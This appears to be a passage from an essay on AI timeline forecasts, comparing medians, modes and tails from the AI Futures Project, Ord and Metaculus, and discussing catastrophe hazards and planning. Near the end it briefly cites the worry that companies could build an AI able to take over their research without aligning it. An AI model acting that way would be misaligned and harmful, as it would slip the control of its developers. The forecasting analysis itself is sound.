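| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These three people work together and use the same model, though each chooses their own settings. Their medians are about two years apart, but their 90th percentiles are forty years apart. A reader pointed out in a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog that Kokotajlo's median for the harder milestone in Ord's graph was by then November 2028.

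METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November 2026. In their November update, they all thought it likely that an AI able to replace every human AI researcher would arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that an AI matching top experts at nearly everything would arrive before 2028.

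Not everyone moved as far. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI who now works at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo gave slightly better than even odds that AI research would be fully automated in 2027. Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that AI research would speed itself up enormously within three years, and his median for full automation was 2040. Ord's forecast predates METR's estimate.

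In *When will the first general AI system be devised*, Barnett (2020) asked Metaculus users a similar question, about when someone would devise, test and publicly announce such a system. Their median was April 2030 in early 2025, October 2033 that autumn, and February 2033 in early September 2026. After the November update it was 15 April 2030, almost the same as in early 2025. The median moved more than three years in each direction within two years, and none of the catastrophes usually considered happened during that time.

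### An old mode and a new median

Early in 2026 several newspapers reported that the forecast in *AI 2027* had moved later. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Kokotajlo's forecast had become later, but by much less than the articles suggested, because they compared two different statistics.

In a note added to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the group explains that 2027 was its mode, or single most likely year, at publication and that its medians were somewhat later. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls that the scenario's overall schedule was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time they published, that median had moved to 2028 and only the mode was still 2027.

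The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a correction from January 2026, names the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror. All four compared the old mode with a date from the group's new model and presented that date as Kokotajlo's view. But the date was the model's output with every setting at its median value, and the website displayed Lifland's settings by default.

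Compared like with like, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of two or three years, and his mode had moved from 2027 to 2028. In October, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still wrongly reported that he had moved his median from 2027 to 2034, when his actual median was in 2028.

Setting every input to its median doesn't generally produce the median forecast. Suppose a milestone needs two independent pieces of work, each with a constant hazard and a median of five years. A model with both inputs at their medians gives five years. But both pieces are finished by then in only a quarter of cases, and the true median is almost nine years.

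Confusing the mode with the median causes an error only because these forecasts are skewed. In a symmetrical forecast, the two fall on the same date. A long right tail makes the median later but leaves the mode where it was, so a newspaper that switches from one to the other makes the gap between them look like a change of mind. Similarly, if a forecaster who had ignored nuclear war began to account for it, their median would move later but their most likely year would stay the same.

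### "As fast as technically feasible"

In January the AI Futures Project described its overall forecasts as forecasts of "what will happen in the world", that is, as all-in forecasts. In August Lifland and colleagues admitted that, although their supplementary notes had implied they were adjusting for slowdowns with non-technical causes, such as government intervention, they hadn't thought much about it, and some of them had been assuming the opposite. So it is unclear whether the earlier numbers, including the curve that Ord reproduced, were all-in forecasts.

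They decided to forecast from then on what happens if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. They consider this more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are.

The change helps because the forecast now changes only when the technical evidence changes, and the group can estimate the effect of a policy separately, as it did for Anthropic's training delay. It also helps because the group wants governments to slow AI down. If its warnings began to succeed, an honest all-in forecast would move later, and the press would report that the forecasters had become less worried.

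Most readers want to know when transformative AI will arrive, and a forecast that leaves out the chance of a treaty doesn't tell them. Someone deciding whether to retrain needs that chance included, but nobody at the AI Futures Project now provides such a forecast. A reader of the August update asked for a companion forecast of the policy side, calling it half the battle.

The condition is also unclear about which slowdowns it excludes. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would slow AI, but not deliberately, and it isn't a technical obstacle. The August wording seems to exclude an invasion from the forecast, while the November update assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which on a plain reading leaves it in. A collapse in funding raises the same difficulty.

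A conditional forecast is also hard to prove wrong. If the United States and China agree to stop large training runs in March 2027, the forecast for that year lapses and critics can't count it as a miss. Even a slowdown as small as Anthropic's six-week delay breaks the August condition if read literally, though presumably not the November one. It would help if the group stated in advance how large a slowdown would void the forecast.

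### Halstead's doubts about the model

With interruptions excluded, any remaining tail must come from doubts about the technical problem. Halstead's August forecast shows how large that tail can be. With Halstead's settings, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought these figures were too confident and lowered them to 60% and 80%.

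The main reason was unknown unknowns, which Halstead expected to make the date later on balance. Another was that the reliability of AI systems' judgement, and their alignment, might become the bottleneck. AI is speeding up programming at a growing rate, but that trend could flatten if AI systems' technical skill improves faster than their trustworthiness. Some adjustments made the date earlier. Halstead expected more spending on AI hardware than the model assumed, and took early results on AI's research judgement as a sign that human-level coding was also nearer.

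Halstead separately adjusted the time between an Automated Coder and an AI that matches top experts at everything. The model leaves out the chance that AI will speed up chip design, so Halstead capped this interval at two, five or ten years in three-quarters of the simulated futures. Halstead also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulated futures, to allow for research steps that can't run in parallel.

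None of these reasons involves catastrophe. Yet lowering the probability of arrival by January 2035 from 90% to 80% doubles the chance that it comes later or never, and Halstead's final 90th percentile is January 2050, fifteen years later than the model's. The annual chance of a halt would have to be between 4% and 8% to lower the model's two figures by as much, but the surveys of nuclear and pandemic risk support 0.3% at most. Halstead's general distrust of the model therefore moved the forecast more than nuclear war and pandemics plausibly could.

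The adjusted curve's hazard rate also falls over time, as it does when forecasters are unsure how hard a problem is. Half of the probability remaining in 2030 falls between 2030 and 2035, a rate of about 13% of the remainder per year. Half of what is left then falls between 2035 and 2050, a rate of under 5% per year.

Lifland's reasons are similar. Lifland's earlier model gave December 2028 as the arrival date for an AI slightly better than an Automated Coder, but Lifland instinctively guessed 2030, which now looks more accurate. Lifland also shifts the new model's date later, though by less because this model has had more testing, and adds a little time for a possible shortage of useful training data.

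### Adding catastrophe back in

To account for catastrophe or delay, readers can adjust an arrival date that assumes no disruption using two numbers from the published curve: how early the arrivals before the median tend to be, and how fast the cumulative probability is rising at the median. For small hazards, this gives nearly the same answer as the full formula.

In March, Kokotajlo's median was four years away. His forecast puts 35% on the four-year presidential term that contains the median, so the cumulative probability rises by about 9 percentage points a year during that term. If the half of arrivals that come before the median take 2.5 years on average, a halt hazard of 0.5% a year lowers the probability of arrival by the original median date by about 0.6 percentage points (0.5 × 2.5 × 0.5%). At 9 points a year, that delays the median by a little under a month.

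Ord's median is twelve years away. In the cases where transformative AI arrives before then, it takes about six years on average, so the same hazard lowers the chance of arrival by the median date by 1.5 percentage points. A smooth curve through Ord's percentiles rises by only about 2 points a year just after the median, so the hazard delays the median by about nine months.

| Halt hazard per year | Median 4 years away | Median 12 years away |
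|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 3 days later | 1 month later |
| 0.3% | 2 weeks later | 5–6 months later |
| 0.5% | just under 1 month later | 9 months later |

The correction is about ten times as large for the longer forecast, although its median is only three times as distant, because that forecast is exposed to the hazard for longer and its flatter curve takes more time to recover each lost percentage point. After the November update the correction is even smaller, about a day or two for a forecaster whose median is the end of 2027.

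The tails change more, because Ord puts 10% of the probability more than a century away, and a hazard of 0.5% a year has a 39% chance of causing a halt within a century. On the same smooth curve, the overall chance that AI never arrives is roughly one in seven. These figures treat Ord's forecast as one that assumes no disruption, but the essay doesn't specify whether it does. If Ord already counted catastrophes, the figures count them twice.

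A deliberate slowdown could matter far more than war. If Kokotajlo's March curve assumes no international agreement to slow AI, adding a 20% chance of one that causes a ten-year delay moves the median to the date at which the original curve reaches 62.5%. That date is January 2033, about two years later than the original median. The chance of an agreement is the largest omission from the AI Futures Project's forecasts and one of the hardest to estimate.

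### Why nobody can score the end of the world

Metaculus seems to offer the missing all-in forecast, although it can't reward users for correctly predicting a catastrophe that ends the site. Its question about general AI has no condition attached, and users list a war over Taiwan, government regulation and a loss of funding among the factors that could affect the date.

Someone who believes humanity has a 5% chance of going extinct by 2100 will get the best score on a yes-or-no question about it by answering zero, because the answer can only be scored if humanity survives. A smaller disaster has the same effect if it destroys the forecasting website or its records.

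The same problem affects forecasts of arrival dates. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 85% chance that AI arrives by 2040, a 5% chance that it arrives later, and a 10% chance that a war destroys the platform first. Only the first two outcomes can produce a score. Under the usual scoring rules, the forecaster gets the best expected score by dividing the whole 100% between those two in the same proportion, which gives 94% for arrival by 2040. The reported forecast then leaves out the 10% chance of war and adds most of it to the chance of arrival by 2040.

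This can make a forecast earlier than an undisrupted one. With the arrival hazard of 5% and halt hazard of 0.5% used earlier, the undisrupted median is 13.9 years and the all-in median is 14.5. If a halt also ends the scoring, the best-scoring forecast has a median of 12.6 years, because it covers only the futures in which AI comes first. As with the conditional mean, those futures are weighted toward early arrivals.

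A disaster that leaves the platform running is hardly easier to score, because the question stays open until December 2199. A user who correctly expects AI never to arrive will have died about a century before the points are awarded. In early 2025, Metaculus users put 1.7% on dates after 2199. Given the rest of their curve, this implies a halt hazard of 0.1% to 0.2% a year if they were certain the technical problem could be solved, and less if they weren't. That hazard is within the range from the surveys. But the 1.7% would probably be low whatever users believed, because they aren't rewarded for raising it.

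Many users no doubt answer honestly anyway, because points awarded in 2199 are not what motivates them. A bet can also avoid the problem by paying the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky has to return $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. Both can care about the outcome while they are alive. But the price of such a bet also reflects interest rates and trust, so it is a poor measure of small probabilities.

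### Whether to plan for the whole curve

Ord argues that people should plan for the whole distribution instead of picking a date from it. Experts who know the evidence still disagree widely, and each of them is unsure, so anyone making a narrow forecast would have to be very confident that their own side is right. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't ignore the risk just because a quiet year is also credible. Governments can't wait for the uncertainty to resolve either, because by then it would be too late for any careful response.

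If transformative AI came late, it would also arrive in a different world. Ord suggests that by 2035 a bubble may have burst and other companies may have replaced today's leaders, while export controls may have pushed China into building a better chip industry of its own. China may have invaded Taiwan, and AI may have caused double-digit unemployment. Plans that depend on the people now in charge would be of little use. People who had staked their reputations on an early date might no longer have anyone listening to them.

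Some of the most valuable projects take years to produce results. In 2009, Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. AI governance was hardly a field ten years ago and now employs hundreds of people. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after they consider AI timelines.

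That estimate depends heavily on the forecast. If *p* is the chance that AI arrives before a project produces results, the project has to be 1/(1 − *p*) times as valuable as a quick one to be worth choosing. Ord gives a 20% chance of AI within five years, so a five-year project has to be only 1.25 times as valuable. Kokotajlo's March curve gives about 50%, so the project has to be twice as valuable, and at 80% it would have to be five times as valuable. Ord notes that people's best option is often several times better than their second best. Slow projects can therefore still be worth choosing with a 50% chance of being too late, but at 80% only exceptional ones are.

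Ord also concedes two arguments for putting most effort into early dates. The world is least prepared for early arrival, so society should hedge against it more than it does. Work on AI safety and governance is also probably more neglected now than it will be later, which in some cases matters more than the risk of finishing too late. If the field becomes twice as crowded in five years and extra work is then worth half as much, a project with an 80% chance of being in time has only 40% of its apparent value.

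The November forecasts strengthened the case for early dates. Lifland and colleagues call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow frontier development, because companies are not on track to align an AI that could take over their research. Ord's comparison leaves out that a successful effort to pause or slow development would create the extra time that slow projects need. Todd's review of recent forecasts also supports early dates. It found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that treating their six-month predictions as six to eighteen months would have worked well.

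Others think the reaction has gone too far. Tadepalli, who had earlier written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, objects in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that they concern only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from superhuman AI researchers to AI that beats experts in every field, because it may need data from outside the laboratory that takes time to collect. METR's report contains no evidence about that step. Kokotajlo argues, in the discussion with Erdil, that AI will stop needing so much data once research accelerates. That may be right, but it is a prediction, so a fair amount of probability still belongs on later dates.

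Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, takes a position between the two camps. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it assumes more time than that, or if it has no fallback should no such AI arrive in 2027. That seems the right test for a whole community's efforts, though few individuals can meet it alone. Someone who can influence a decision about a pause next year should work on that, while a student with a rare talent for slow research may still do best to continue it.

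How much to invest in preparing for late AI also depends on why it would be late. Safety researchers who start training today will be in great demand if an international agreement holds AI back until 2040, and they will also be useful if AI turns out to be harder to build than expected. If AI is late because a nuclear war has destroyed the laboratories, their training will have been largely wasted, and stores of food and seed would have helped more. Ord's 80% for a slow book and Kokotajlo's 24% for the terms after the next two don't separate these cases. A funder who uses either figure to justify long-term AI projects should first subtract the chance that catastrophe causes the delay. Based on the survey figures, that chance is small for the next ten or twenty years but no longer small by the far end of Ord's curve.
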